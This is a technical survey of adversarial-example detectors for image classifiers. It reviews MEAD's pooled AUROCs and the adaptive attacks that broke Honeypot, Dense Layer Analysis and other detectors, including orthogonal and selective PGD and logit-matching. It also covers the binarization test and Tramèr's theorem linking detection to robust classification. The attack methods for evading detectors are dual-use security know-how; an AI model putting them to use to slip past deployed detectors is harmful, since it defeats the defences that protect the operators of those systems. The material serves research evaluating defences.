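The tests used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and grouped the attacks by distance and budget. Each of the seven L1 budgets had a group of four PGD attacks, one per objective. The largest L1 budget allows an average change of about three brightness steps per colour value in a CIFAR-10 image. Under L∞, three algorithms each used all four objectives, for a total of 12 attacks, and some groups had a 13th. The largest L∞ budget, 0.5, is enough to turn any image a uniform grey, so it is a poor test of whether detectors catch hidden changes.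 A few attacks, including one that rotates and shifts the picture, formed their own group.

The L1 results give the cleanest comparison, because each single-objective score there comes from exactly one attack. Under L∞, even the scores for a single objective pool three or four attacks. These are the AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over the seven L1 budgets:

| Detector | Cross-entropy | KL divergence | Fisher–Rao | Gini | All four |
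|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD-BU | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.698 | 0.743 | 0.509 |
| LID | 0.696 | 0.694 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.508 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.735 | 0.754 |
| MagNet | 0.498 | 0.497 | 0.491 | 0.501 | 0.496 |
| NSS | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.629 |

### Why the scores fell

Gini attacks caused almost all of feature squeezing's drop in AUROC. The detector scored about 0.93 against attacks using any one of the three usual objectives, but 0.735 against Gini attacks alone. Testing it against all four attacks at once did not lower the score further.

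The scores of KD-BU and LID dropped for a different reason. No single attack brought either detector below 0.69 on average, yet both ended near 0.51 against all the attacks together. They must have missed different versions of different images, so at least one of the four versions of an image often got through. Under L1, both detectors caught Gini attacks most easily, so testers can't use one attack as the hardest for every detector.

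Under L1, MagNet was already at chance against each attack alone, so pooling the attacks could hardly lower its score. It did much better under L∞, averaging 0.78 against the pooled attacks and about 0.80 against each objective alone. Its L∞ scores rose steeply with the perturbation budget, from 0.59 at 0.03125 to 0.98 at 0.5, which suggests that it mostly detects large changes.

Granese, Picot and colleagues call NSS by far the best of the five detectors. It lost only about five points under L1, and on MNIST it averaged 0.968 under that distance. Its lead is less clear on CIFAR-10, where feature squeezing scored higher under both L1 and L2, and MagNet scored higher under L∞. NSS ranks first there only on the average across the three distances and the rotation attack, with 0.72 against 0.66 for feature squeezing.

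NSS also had the worst single result in the CIFAR-10 tests, an AUROC of 0.094 against a group of 13 attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.125. One of the 13, Square, almost certainly caused this result alone. Square makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help, without using gradients. The AUROC was also exactly 0.094 for each of the four objectives taken separately, and Square was the only attack common to all those subsets. An AUROC that low means that NSS rated most Square images as more natural than ordinary photographs. Against PGD at the same budget, NSS scored 0.996 even with all four objectives pooled.

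### When one attack looks worse than four

Feature squeezing scores 0.754 against all four attacks, slightly higher than its 0.735 against Gini attacks alone. Granese, Picot and colleagues attribute this to the rule that discards failed attacks. Under that rule the two scores cover different sets of images, because an image counts towards the Gini score only if the Gini attack fooled the classifier, but counts towards the pooled score if any of the four did. If the images were the same, the pooled score could not be higher, because each added attack can only make it harder to flag every version of an image.

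Suppose a cross-entropy attack works on all 100 images and a Gini attack works on 60 of them. The detector flags every cross-entropy version but only 30 of the 60 Gini versions, so it scores 50% in the Gini test. In the pooled test it scores 70%, because it catches the same 30 images plus the 40 on which the Gini attack failed.

Gini attacks failed more often. On MNIST, with an L1 budget of 40, the cross-entropy attack fooled the classifier on 85% of images and the Gini attack on 54%. The pooled score is therefore not a strict lower limit on the single-attack scores. To get a strict limit, a tester would have to compute all the scores on the same images or report how often each attack worked.

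### What a guess would score

Each ordinary image gets one suspicion score, while each attacked image gets several, of which only the lowest counts. The pooled AUROC is the probability that this lowest score is higher than the score of a random ordinary image. An AUROC of 0.5 therefore does not mean that the detector does no better than chance, as it normally would.

A detector that gives every image an independent random score has an AUROC of 1/(k + 1) against k attacks that have fooled the classifier. It ranks an ordinary image correctly against the k attacked versions only if the ordinary image has the lowest of the k + 1 scores, which happens with probability 1/(k + 1). The ROC curve gives the same result, because at a false positive rate of α the detector flags all k versions with probability αᵏ, and the area under that curve is 1/(k + 1). For four attacks, the AUROC is 0.2, and at a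 5% false positive rate the detector would flag all four versions of an image about six times in a million.

Another useless detector gives each picture a random score but gives all altered versions of that picture the same score. It gets 0.5, because the lowest of the four scores is the same as the others. Chance level therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how strongly the scores of the altered versions are correlated.

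The rule is also hard on a detector with some real skill. The last column here assumes bell-shaped scores and a detector with an AUROC of 0.70 against each attack alone, again with independent scores:

| Attacks that fooled the classifier | Random guessing | A detector with 0.70 per attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 12 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

KD-BU's 0.509 lies between the 0.41 in this table and the 0.70 it would have kept if it had scored all four versions of an image identically. A weak detector with partly independent errors would get this result, so it doesn't mean that KD-BU was guessing. MagNet's result was almost the same, at 0.496, but MagNet was at chance against each attack separately. Pooling the attacks barely lowered its result, so it probably gave all versions of an image nearly the same score. It seems to have reacted to the picture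 itself and hardly at all to the attack.

In practice k varies from image to image, because some attacks fail. With the L1 budget of 40 on MNIST, an average of 2.67 of the four attacks succeeded. Given that average and each attack's success rate, independent guessing in that group must score between about 0.24 and 0.33.

Granese, Picot and colleagues write that KD-BU is worse than a random detector in most settings. On CIFAR-10, its pooled score was below 0.5 in 14 of the 24 groups, but all 14 contained at least four attacks. Wherever the test counted one attack at a time, KD-BU scored 0.53 or more. It was still of little use, because to catch 95% of the images from the cross-entropy attack under L1, an operator would have had to reject 89% of ordinary images on average.

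### When the rule is fair to the detector

How much one miss in four should count against a detector depends on what the attacker can do. If an attacker can keep uploading altered copies of a picture without penalty until one gets through, one miss is enough, and the pooled score describes this case well. If the service blocks an account at the first flag, the attacker gets one try and has to choose an attack without knowing which one the detector misses. In that case, the scores for single attacks are the relevant ones, and the lowest is a reasonable figure to plan with. For LID under L1, the AUROC is 0.51 against an attacker with unlimited tries and at least 0.69 against an attacker with one try.

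*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025), a study of text detectors, uses this second standard. It defines a detector's generalizability as its performance when the single worst attack is applied to every input. Under the rule in *MEAD*, the worst attack can differ from image to image, which is usually harsher.

A claim that a detector is robust within a budget covers every possible change within that budget. Choosing the worst attack for each image is the right way to test such a claim, but four or even 13 attacks are too few because they sample only a few of those changes. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) criticises inferring robustness against all attacks from success against a fixed set, and pooling the attacks does not remove that objection. The pooled score can therefore underestimate how well a detector handles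 one-off attacks and still overestimate how well it handles the worst case.

Testing against several attacks at once is a fair way to compare two detectors if both face the same attacks on the same classifier. Even then, it favours a detector whose misses fall on the same images over one with as many misses spread across different images. This makes sense only if attackers can retry.

### Detectors that learn one attack

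Three of the MEAD researchers later showed that a trained detector can miss attacks that differ from those in its training data. In *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks*, Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida (2024) trained four small networks to recognise adversarial images from the classifier's raw class scores, each using PGD attacks made with only one of the four objectives. The network trained on Gini attacks caught 0% of the images from a Fisher–Rao attack under L1. The network trained on Fisher–Rao attacks did poorly even on Fisher–Rao images when they were made with the fast gradient sign method and a larger budget.

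They then combined the four networks without further training. Their method chooses the probability whose largest difference from any network's output is as small as possible. This keeps three networks that weren't trained on an attack from outweighing the one that detects it, as they would in a simple average. Suppose that three networks give an image a 5% probability of being adversarial and the fourth gives it 95%. The average is 27.5%, but the method gives 50%, because the three low outputs count no more than one would.

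On the group of 13 attacks where NSS had scored 0.094, the combination scored 0.889. Under L1 with a budget of 40, it scored 0.92, against 0.76 for NSS. NSS was slightly better for small L∞ budgets, which were close to the one used in its training. Some of the combination's advantage comes from training its networks on attacks with a budget of 0.125, four times the budget used for NSS. When Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida trained the networks with the smaller budget, the combination's score on the 13 attacks fell to 0.69. NSS improved only to 0.26 when they trained it with the larger budget.

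These scores were still measured against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida argue that adapting to several detectors at once would take a lot of resources, perhaps too many to be practical, but they leave testing this to future work. In 2017, He and colleagues easily evaded three combined detectors, which gives little reason for confidence in that argument.

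Researchers now often test a detector on attacks it did not see in training. The test of *FeatureLens* (2025) used 16 pairings of training and test attacks, with no attack on both sides of a pair. The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained only on PGD images and still scored well on four other attacks. The researchers separately tested it against an attacker who knew about it.

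Training a detector on many attacks and then testing it on each of them does not show whether it can detect attacks it has not seen. *NeuroTrace* (2026), which describes a detector that records how signals flow through the classifier, makes this distinction explicit. The paper reports a version trained on a mixture of attacks but declines to call the result "attack-agnostic", because the detector had seen every attack in the mixture. For a more direct test, the detector was trained on attacks that use the classifier's parameters and tested on attacks that do not, and then the two groups were swapped.

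Testing unseen attacks one at a time would have exposed feature squeezing's weakness to Gini attacks, if the tests had included them, but not how much worse LID and KD-BU perform against an attacker who can retry. To show that, a tester has to record which images each attack gets past the detector and publish this alongside the separate scores.

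## Four published detectors and the problem of weak adaptive tests

By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence against adversarial examples also attacked it, using what they knew about how it worked. Their results were still often wrong. Detectors that had withstood their designers' adaptive attacks failed when other people attacked them with the same access and the same perturbation budget. In one case the new attack took two and a half hours to develop. The designers' attacks had been poor at finding inputs that evaded detection, like the first white-box attack on the dropout detector in 2017.

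### Thirteen defences with tests of their own

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimated that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks had grown from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They circumvented all 13 defences they studied, even though almost all of these had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The defences had been accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences. The team chose them to cover different ideas and left none out of their report. The designers of 12 of the 13 replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

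The new attacks needed only well-known techniques. Designers had often tested their defences with an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence, without considering how the attack would need to change.

One of the 13 was a detector by Kevin Roth and colleagues called The Odds Are Odd. It adds random noise to an image and watches how the classifier's raw class scores change. Let m(x) be the lead of the predicted class over some other class. The detector computes how much of that lead the noise destroys:

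m(x) − average of m(x + δ)

Here δ is the noise, and the detector flags the image if adding noise shrinks the predicted class's lead over any other class by too much. For ordinary images, the lead shrinks only a little. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops just past the boundary between two classes, where a little noise can change the label back. PGD pushes the image deep into the wrong class, which gives that class an abnormally large lead that noise can shrink by more.

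Roth and colleagues tried to evade their own detector by averaging PGD over many samples of noise, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. The label did survive more often, but its lead was still abnormally large. They claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 per pixel.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They picked an ordinary image xₜ from another class and searched for an altered image x′ with the same raw class scores:

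minimise ‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the list of scores. An image that copies the scores of an ordinary picture has an ordinary lead, and it turns out to be about as resistant to noise as an ordinary picture too. The attack changed the label every time, and the detector caught 17% of the images. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged over the noise, as Roth and colleagues had done, the detector caught none, which is fewer than the share of ordinary images it flags by mistake. The averaging had been a sound idea all along, but it was attached to an objective that produced conspicuous images.

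A reader can sometimes spot a weak adaptive test from the published numbers. Another of the 13 defences detects adversarial speech recordings by checking whether the transcript of the first half of a recording matches the first half of the full transcript. Its designers tried three adaptive attacks, and one often failed even though they set no limit on the distortion. An attacker with no limit could substitute a different recording, so such an attack should succeed every time. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected several details of the attack, it did. The median distortion was 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for a system with no detector.

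They advised against turning their own attacks into a standard test, because anyone can build a weak defence that happens to stop a given attack. *AutoAttack*, the best automated tool at the time, could not be applied directly to detectors. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a "persistent cycle" of defences and the adaptive attacks that break them.

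### How a weighted sum wastes the budget

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, found a fault in the objective that most people use to attack a detector, a weighted sum like the one Yun and colleagues minimised:

L(x′) + λ · g(x′)

The loss L falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label the attacker wants. The suspicion score g is shifted so that the detector flags an input when g is positive, and λ is the weight on evasion.

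The sum can be low even when the attack has failed. With a large λ, the search may end at an image whose suspicion score is far below the detector's threshold but which the classifier still labels correctly. Every change that pushed the score further below the threshold used up budget that could have gone into changing the label. Bryniarski and colleagues call this perturbation waste. It also happens when the classifier is very sure of the wrong label but the detector flags the image.

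An attacker who faces only a classifier has a single quantity to minimise, because clipping each pixel keeps the image within the budget. No similar operation can keep an image below a detector's threshold.

Tuning λ may not solve the problem, because a value that works at the start of a search may not work later. Suppose an image has two pixels, the gradient of the classification loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the suspicion score is (−0.6, 0.8). A small step against the weighted sum lowers both quantities only if λ is between 0.6 and about 1.7. If the suspicion gradient later shrinks to a tenth of its length and nothing else changes, λ has to be between 6 and about 17. No single value works at both points, so an attacker who tries several fixed values may conclude that the detector is robust.

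### Selective and orthogonal steps

Bryniarski and colleagues dropped λ and gave each step a single aim. In their selective method, steps lower the classification loss until the image has the wanted label, then lower the suspicion score. If one of those later steps loses the label, the search goes back to lowering the classification loss.

This removes the need to balance the two aims, but the steps can undo each other. In the two-pixel example, a step of size α against (1, 0) lowers the classification loss by α and raises the suspicion score by 0.6α. The next step, which lowers the suspicion score, reverses part of the drop in classification loss. Yun and colleagues measured the two directions on their own detector and found that such conflicts are common.

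The orthogonal method takes the same turns but removes from each step the part that would affect the other aim. Let a be the gradient of the quantity to be lowered and b the gradient of the other one. The attack subtracts from a its component along b:

a − (a · b / ‖b‖²) b

With a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8), a · b is −0.6 and ‖b‖² is 1, so the component of a along b is −0.6 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, −0.48). Subtracting it from a leaves (0.64, 0.48). Moving the image by −α times this vector lowers the classification loss by 0.64α, instead of the α from using a itself. The suspicion score does not change, because 0.64 × (−0.6) + 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. This holds exactly only for very small steps, since both gradients change with the image.

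The paper's printed equation has the projection the wrong way round. In this example it would give (1.6, 0), a longer step in the original direction. The surrounding text makes clear that the intended step is at right angles to the other gradient.

### Honeypot, broken twice

Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four detectors that they describe as previously unbroken. The best documented is Honeypot, from *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2019). Honeypot deliberately plants weaknesses in the classifier that attacks are meant to find first.

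For each label, the designers choose a faint pattern of small squares, called a trapdoor, and train the classifier to give that label to any image containing the pattern. They record the average signals that trapdoored images produce in the layer just before the output. An attack that alters an image to get a given label should end up using the trapdoor as a shortcut and produce similar signals. The detector compares each image's signals with the recorded ones and flags the image if they are too alike. Against six attacks that did not account for the trapdoors, on four datasets, it caught at least 94% of adversarial images at a 5% false positive rate.

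Shan and colleagues supported the design with a proof that an image whose signals resemble the trapdoor's will very probably get the trapdoor's label. Guaranteeing detection would require the converse, that every image with a wrong label resembles a trapdoor. They acknowledged that they had not proved this and relied on experiments instead.

Many of their adaptive experiments created adversarial images by attacking a different network, then tried those images on the protected classifier. The other network was either a version of the classifier with the trapdoors pruned or unlearned, or a clean classifier that had never had any. At most 6.7% of these transfer attacks worked, but Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The low rates show that the trapdoors had changed the classifier a good deal, but they are little evidence of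 how well it would resist a direct attack.

Nicholas Carlini offered to test the detector after a conference had accepted the paper. As Carlini (2020) reports in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, he began with the ordinary weighted sum and tuned λ by hand. He found that 5 was too small and 10 too large, but 8 worked and lowered the AUROC to 0.46. Shan and colleagues had tried the same formula and reported an AUROC of 0.76 against their strongest adaptive attacks, even with a budget 6.3 times as large. Carlini could not explain why his attempt worked and theirs did not.

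He then alternated between the two aims and made the steps that targeted the label orthogonal to the detector's gradient, an early form of the method in the 2021 paper. The AUROC fell to 0.02 at the same budget of 8/255. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary images, the detector caught none of the adversarial ones. The attacker did not need to know the recorded signals either, because ordinary attacks on the classifier tend to fall into the trapdoors, and averaging the signals of the resulting images gives a good estimate of the recorded ones.

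Shan and colleagues added these attacks to the final version of their paper, along with two countermeasures. One has the detector compare only a random selection of the signals, and the other gives each label several trapdoors. On MNIST, using a random 5% of the signals reduced the success rate of an attacker who knew the trapdoors from almost 90% to 40%. Using several trapdoors per label helped only a little. They called these results preliminary and asked for stronger attacks.

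Bryniarski and colleagues attacked a version with random selection on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 0.01 and a 5% false positive rate, their orthogonal attack succeeded every time, while the original evaluation had reported a 2% attack success rate. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the attack images evaded the detector. Random selection probably helped little because an image whose signals differ from the trapdoor's almost everywhere also differs in most random selections.

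### Three more detectors

Dense Layer Analysis (*DLA*), by Sperl, Kao and colleagues (2019), trains a second network to recognise adversarial images from the signals in the classifier's dense layers, where every unit is connected to every unit of the layer before. Metzen and colleagues had earlier attached a similar detector to an intermediate layer. In tests on CIFAR-10 with attacks that were not designed to evade DLA, it missed an average of 16% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 22% of ordinary ones.

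For their adaptive test, Sperl and colleagues reused Carlini and Wagner's 2017 loss and published code. On MNIST, the attack worked 99% of the time and needed 62% more distortion than it did against the unprotected classifier. On CIFAR-10, it worked 84.1% of the time, and the average L2 distance rose from 0.14 to 5.06. Sperl and colleagues called this a significant improvement in security.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no limit on distortion, so a success rate of 84% should have raised doubts for the same reason as in the speech example. So should the distance, which increased about 36-fold, while the same kind of attack on Metzen's network had needed only 34% more. Either the dense layers made the detector unusually hard to fool or the search was getting stuck.

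The new attacks settle the question fairly well. If no colour value changes by more than 0.01, the L2 distance for a CIFAR-10 image can't exceed 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.55. Within that limit, the selective attack succeeded 83% of the time at a 5% false positive rate. It therefore worked about as often as the original adaptive attack, with at most about a ninth of the distortion. The two tests may have used different classifiers and thresholds, but that could hardly account for such a large gap. Sperl and colleagues confirmed the result.

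The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector, by Jinyu Tian and colleagues, uses two classifiers. The second starts with an extra layer that uses a wavelet transform to separate an image's coarse structure from its fine detail, then changes the balance between them. The designers expected adversarial images to lie near sharply curved parts of the boundary between classes, where a small shift of the boundary changes the label. The two classifiers should therefore disagree much more about adversarial images than about ordinary ones. In the original tests, the detector's lowest AUROC against any attack was 0.95.

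Jiayang Liu and colleagues borrowed their detector from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in pictures. The detector subtracts each pixel from its neighbour and counts how often each difference value follows another. In a natural picture, neighbouring differences follow regular patterns, and an adversarial change disturbs those patterns. They tested the detector on ImageNet, a collection of relatively large photographs, because small images contain too few pixel pairs for reliable counts.

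Counting also blocks gradient attacks, since a tiny change to a pixel usually changes no count. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the counts with a smooth approximation so that they could compute gradients. They also trained a small neural network to replace the detector's ensemble of simple classifiers, which was written in code they could not easily use. They tested only the simpler of the two sets of counts in the original paper, arguing that the more complex set follows the same principle and adds little. Their result is good evidence that the counts they tested do not reliably reveal adversarial images, but weaker evidence about the full detector that Liu and colleagues published.

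The success rates for all four detectors are for a budget of 0.01 per pixel and a 5% false positive rate:

| Detector | Dataset | Original evaluation | Selective | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | CIFAR-10 | at most 13% | 83% | 37% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | CIFAR-10 | at most 9% | 91% | 93% |
| Steganalysis | ImageNet | 3% | – | 98.8% |

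An attack counts as a success here only if the classifier gives the image one particular wrong label, chosen at random, and the detector does not flag the image. This is harder than causing any wrong label, so the new success rates, if anything, understate the detectors' weakness. At the more usual budget of 8/255, the better of the two methods reached 100% success on every detector. The steganalysis detector could process only one image per second, so Bryniarski and colleagues ran only the orthogonal attack on it.

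The orthogonal method is not always better. On Dense Layer Analysis, it succeeded less than half as often as the selective method, possibly because subtracting the shared component of two gradients leaves very little when they point in almost opposite directions. A tester who had used only the orthogonal attack would have reported that Dense Layer Analysis withstood 63% of attacks at the smaller budget, and the report would have looked rigorous. Bryniarski and colleagues discourage applying their method without considering the detector.

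### Scores below chance

The attacks left the detectors with AUROCs below 0.5, except for steganalysis, which ended almost exactly at 0.5. At a budget of 8/255, the best attacks on each detector succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time, even with thresholds that rejected half of all ordinary images. Rejecting images at random at the same rate would have stopped half of these attacks.

Both attack methods push the suspicion score below the range for ordinary images because they keep lowering it as long as the image has the label the attacker wants. For Honeypot, this means making the image's signals less and less like the trapdoor's. Ordinary images resemble the trapdoor slightly by chance, and the attack removes even this slight resemblance.

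If the defender reversed Honeypot to flag inputs with low scores, its AUROC against Carlini's attack would rise from 0.02 to 0.98. But the original detector's AUROC against ordinary attacks was at least 0.97, so the reversed detector's would be 0.03 or less against some of them. An attacker could then evade it by running a standard attack from a public library.

Yun and colleagues avoid this by flagging both extremes. For a 5% false positive rate, the defender could flag the highest 2.5% and lowest 2.5% of ordinary scores. That detector would catch standard attacks as well as those that overshoot.

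An attacker who knows about the change can evade it by stopping earlier. The suspicion score starts above the ordinary range and ends below it, so it passes through that range on the way down. The attacker can draw an ordinary image at random, note its score and stop when the altered image reaches the same score. Over many attacks, the adversarial scores then have the same distribution as the ordinary ones. The AUROC is 0.5 whether the defender treats high or low scores as suspicious, and the detection rate equals the false positive rate for any range of scores the defender flags.

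Bryniarski and colleagues did not run this attack, and it might occasionally fail, for instance if the search overshoots its target range. Still, reaching an ordinary score should generally be easier than exceeding it. Tramèr and colleagues did something very similar when they copied the class scores of an ordinary picture.

An AUROC of 0.02 is therefore no worse for the defender than 0.5 once the attacker expects both extremes to be flagged. It does show that the attacker can push the scores of altered images well below those of clean ones. Against the steganalysis detector, Bryniarski and colleagues found it hard to push an altered image's score below the original's, but matching the original's score was enough to evade detection.

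### Planting an adversarial example

In all these weak tests, nobody knew whether the attack could have found an adversarial example if one existed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to check in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. The tester modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then runs the same attack on the modified classifier. If the attack finds nothing, its failure on the real system is little evidence that the system is robust.

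The binarization test is named for its modified classifier, which has only two labels. For each picture, the tester makes 999 random variants inside the budget and one at its edge, with every colour value changed by the full ε. The tester runs the picture and its variants through every layer of the original classifier except the last, then trains a new last layer to give one label to the picture and the 999 inner variants and the other label to the edge variant. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the edge variant is an adversarial example by construction. Otherwise, the tester skips the picture.

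The test score is the share of pictures on which the attack finds an adversarial example, whether the planted one or another. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 pictures from CIFAR-10 and set the pass mark at 0.95. They also ran a random search on each modified classifier. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test is too easy to be informative.

When a defense includes a detector, the planted example must also get past it, so in the regular form of the test the tester keeps drawing variants at the edge until the detector accepts one. But the detector was built for a different classification problem and may flag almost nothing in the modified one, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass the test.

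The inverted form closes this loophole by reversing the detector's decisions. The planted example is now one that the detector flags, and the attack has to find a misclassified image that the detector also flags. Zimmermann and colleagues require an attack to pass both forms because only an attack that takes the detector into account can reliably push the detector's score in either direction.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried this on ML-LOO, a detector by Puyudi Yang and colleagues that nobody had independently re-tested. The original attack, which ignored the detector, scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. It probably did better on the inverted test because that test requires attacks to be flagged, and attacks that ignore a detector tend to be. Zimmermann and colleagues then wrote an attack that fools the classifier while imitating the internal signals of an ordinary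 image. It scored 0.99, and the accuracy of the protected system under attack fell from the 99% originally reported to below 12%.

The test can also uncover programming errors. The attack used to evaluate another defence, which had no detector, scored 0.04 on it. Its designers had left part of the network free to change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed with a perfect score, and the accuracy of the real defence fell from 60% to 1% or less.

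The test flagged 11 of 13 published evaluations as too weak and missed the other two. In one, random search succeeded on more than 75% of pictures, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack worked properly, but the designers had set it to move away from the label the classifier predicted instead of the correct label. When the classifier was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't detect this mistake because the modified classifier always labels the original picture correctly.

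All 13 defences turned out to be weak, so the study is better evidence of how often the test catches a bad evaluation than of how often it rejects a good one. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken their targets. One was the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on Honeypot. Zimmermann and colleagues took its score as a hint that a stronger attack might exist. But the attack had already succeeded on every image at the same budget and false positive rate, so a stronger one could not have done better. It apparently failed the test because finding the planted example was harder than breaking the real detector.

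## Fourteen detection claims checked against a theorem

Breaking a detector usually takes an attack written for that detector, and a failed attack is weak evidence that the detector is robust. Florian Tramèr showed how to judge a detector's reported score without attacking it. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (released 2021, published 2022), he proved that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2. That classifier is far too slow to run, but researchers have measured the robustness of classifiers for years and know roughly what is achievable. Tramèr checked the claims for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier more robust than the best then known.

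### Detecting errors and correcting them

The same factor of two appears in codes for noisy channels. If a sender transmits only 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped digits but correct only one. After one or two flips, the received word is neither 000 nor 111, so the receiver knows there was an error. To recover the message, the receiver picks whichever of the two is closer to the received word. This works if one flip turns 000 into 001, which is still closer to 000, but if two flips turn 000 into 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111.

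In Tramèr's theorem, the ordinary image is the code word and the adversarial image is the garbled message. Rejecting the adversarial image corresponds to detecting the error, and giving it the right label corresponds to correcting it.

The theorem needs exact definitions of robustness. Let x be an ordinary image with correct label y. The robust risk of a classifier f at distance ε is

P[ f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ within ε of x ]

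Now let g be a classifier combined with a detector, so that it outputs either a label or a rejection. Its robust risk with detection is

P[ g(x) ≠ y, or g gives a wrong label to some x̂ within ε of x ]

The combined system may reject altered images without penalty, but rejecting the unaltered image x counts as an error. Otherwise a system that rejected everything would have zero risk. Robust accuracy is one minus the risk, with or without detection.

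### Building the classifier

Given the combined system g, Tramèr's classifier labels an input x̂ as follows:

1. Run g on x̂. If g gives a label, output it.
2. If g rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that g accepts, and output the label g gives to that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose g is robust on x up to distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂. If g accepts x̂, the label it gives is correct, because g never gives a wrong label within distance ε of x.

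If g rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and g accepts x. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first. By the triangle inequality, which states that a detour is never shorter than the direct route,

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

So x′ is also within ε of x. Since g accepted x′ and gives no wrong labels in that range, its label for x′ is y. The new classifier therefore labels every x̂ within ε/2 of x correctly, without access to x, whenever g is robust on x up to ε. Its robust risk at ε/2 is thus no higher than g's robust risk with detection at ε.

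The proof of the converse builds a detector from a classifier robust at ε/2. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. Then the classifier gives that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the result, including the midpoint between it and x. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is right, so this can't happen. Tramèr states the converse for any distance, though the proof needs a midpoint. One always exists under L2 and L∞, but not when distance is the number of changed pixels and that number is odd.

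This detector's robustness lowers its accuracy on unaltered images, because the detector also rejects those close to a boundary between classes. Its accuracy on unaltered images is only the classifier's robust accuracy.

Together, the two results make detection and classification equally hard, apart from computing time and the factor of two. They also carry over known limits, such as proofs that robust classification needs more training data. A limit on classifiers at distance ε becomes a limit on detectors at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 in its example of this, which does not follow from the theorem.)

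### The survey

Tramèr illustrates the theorem with two invented claims about CIFAR-10. The first is a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, and the second is a classifier with a detector that has 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. Most specialists would have doubted the first claim, since the best classifier then reached about 79%. The second is harder to judge because detection has no such record. By the theorem, though, the second claim implies the first, except that the resulting classifier may be slow. Tramèr compares this to one of Scott Aaronson's warning signs that a mathematical proof is wrong, which is that the method would yield "something much stronger and maybe even false".

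To check a real detector, a reader needs its robust accuracy with detection, which few papers report. Tramèr estimated it from other figures:

robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + ordinary error)

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses, and the ordinary error is the share of unaltered images that the classifier mislabels. The sum may count some images more than once because these errors can overlap, so the paper's actual claim may be stronger than the estimate. An AUROC alone can't be used for this calculation because it doesn't fix a threshold. Tramèr chose detectors partly because their papers gave figures he could use, so the 14 are not a random sample.

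For example, the results David Miller and colleagues reported for a CIFAR-10 detector imply a robust accuracy with detection of at least 75% at an L2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, a slow classifier must then exist with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, or about seven brightness steps per colour value. The best classifier known at the time reached 30%.

The survey included several detectors that other researchers had attacked or re-tested, among them those of Grosse, of Feinman and of Roth and their colleagues, and LID. It also covered newer ones by Jayaram Raghuram, Kimin Lee, Yingzhen Li and Susmit Jha, each with colleagues, and by Shiqing Ma and Yingqi Liu. These are 12 of the 16 comparisons:

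| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed at ε, so implied at ε/2 | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | 0.5 (L∞) | 98% | 94% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 (L2) | 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | 8.9 (L2) | 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | 56% | 10% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | 75% | 30% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | 4/255 (L∞) | 96% | 85% |
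| Lee | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
| Li | CIFAR-10 | 26/255 (L∞) | 80% | 44% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (L∞) | 76% | 30% |
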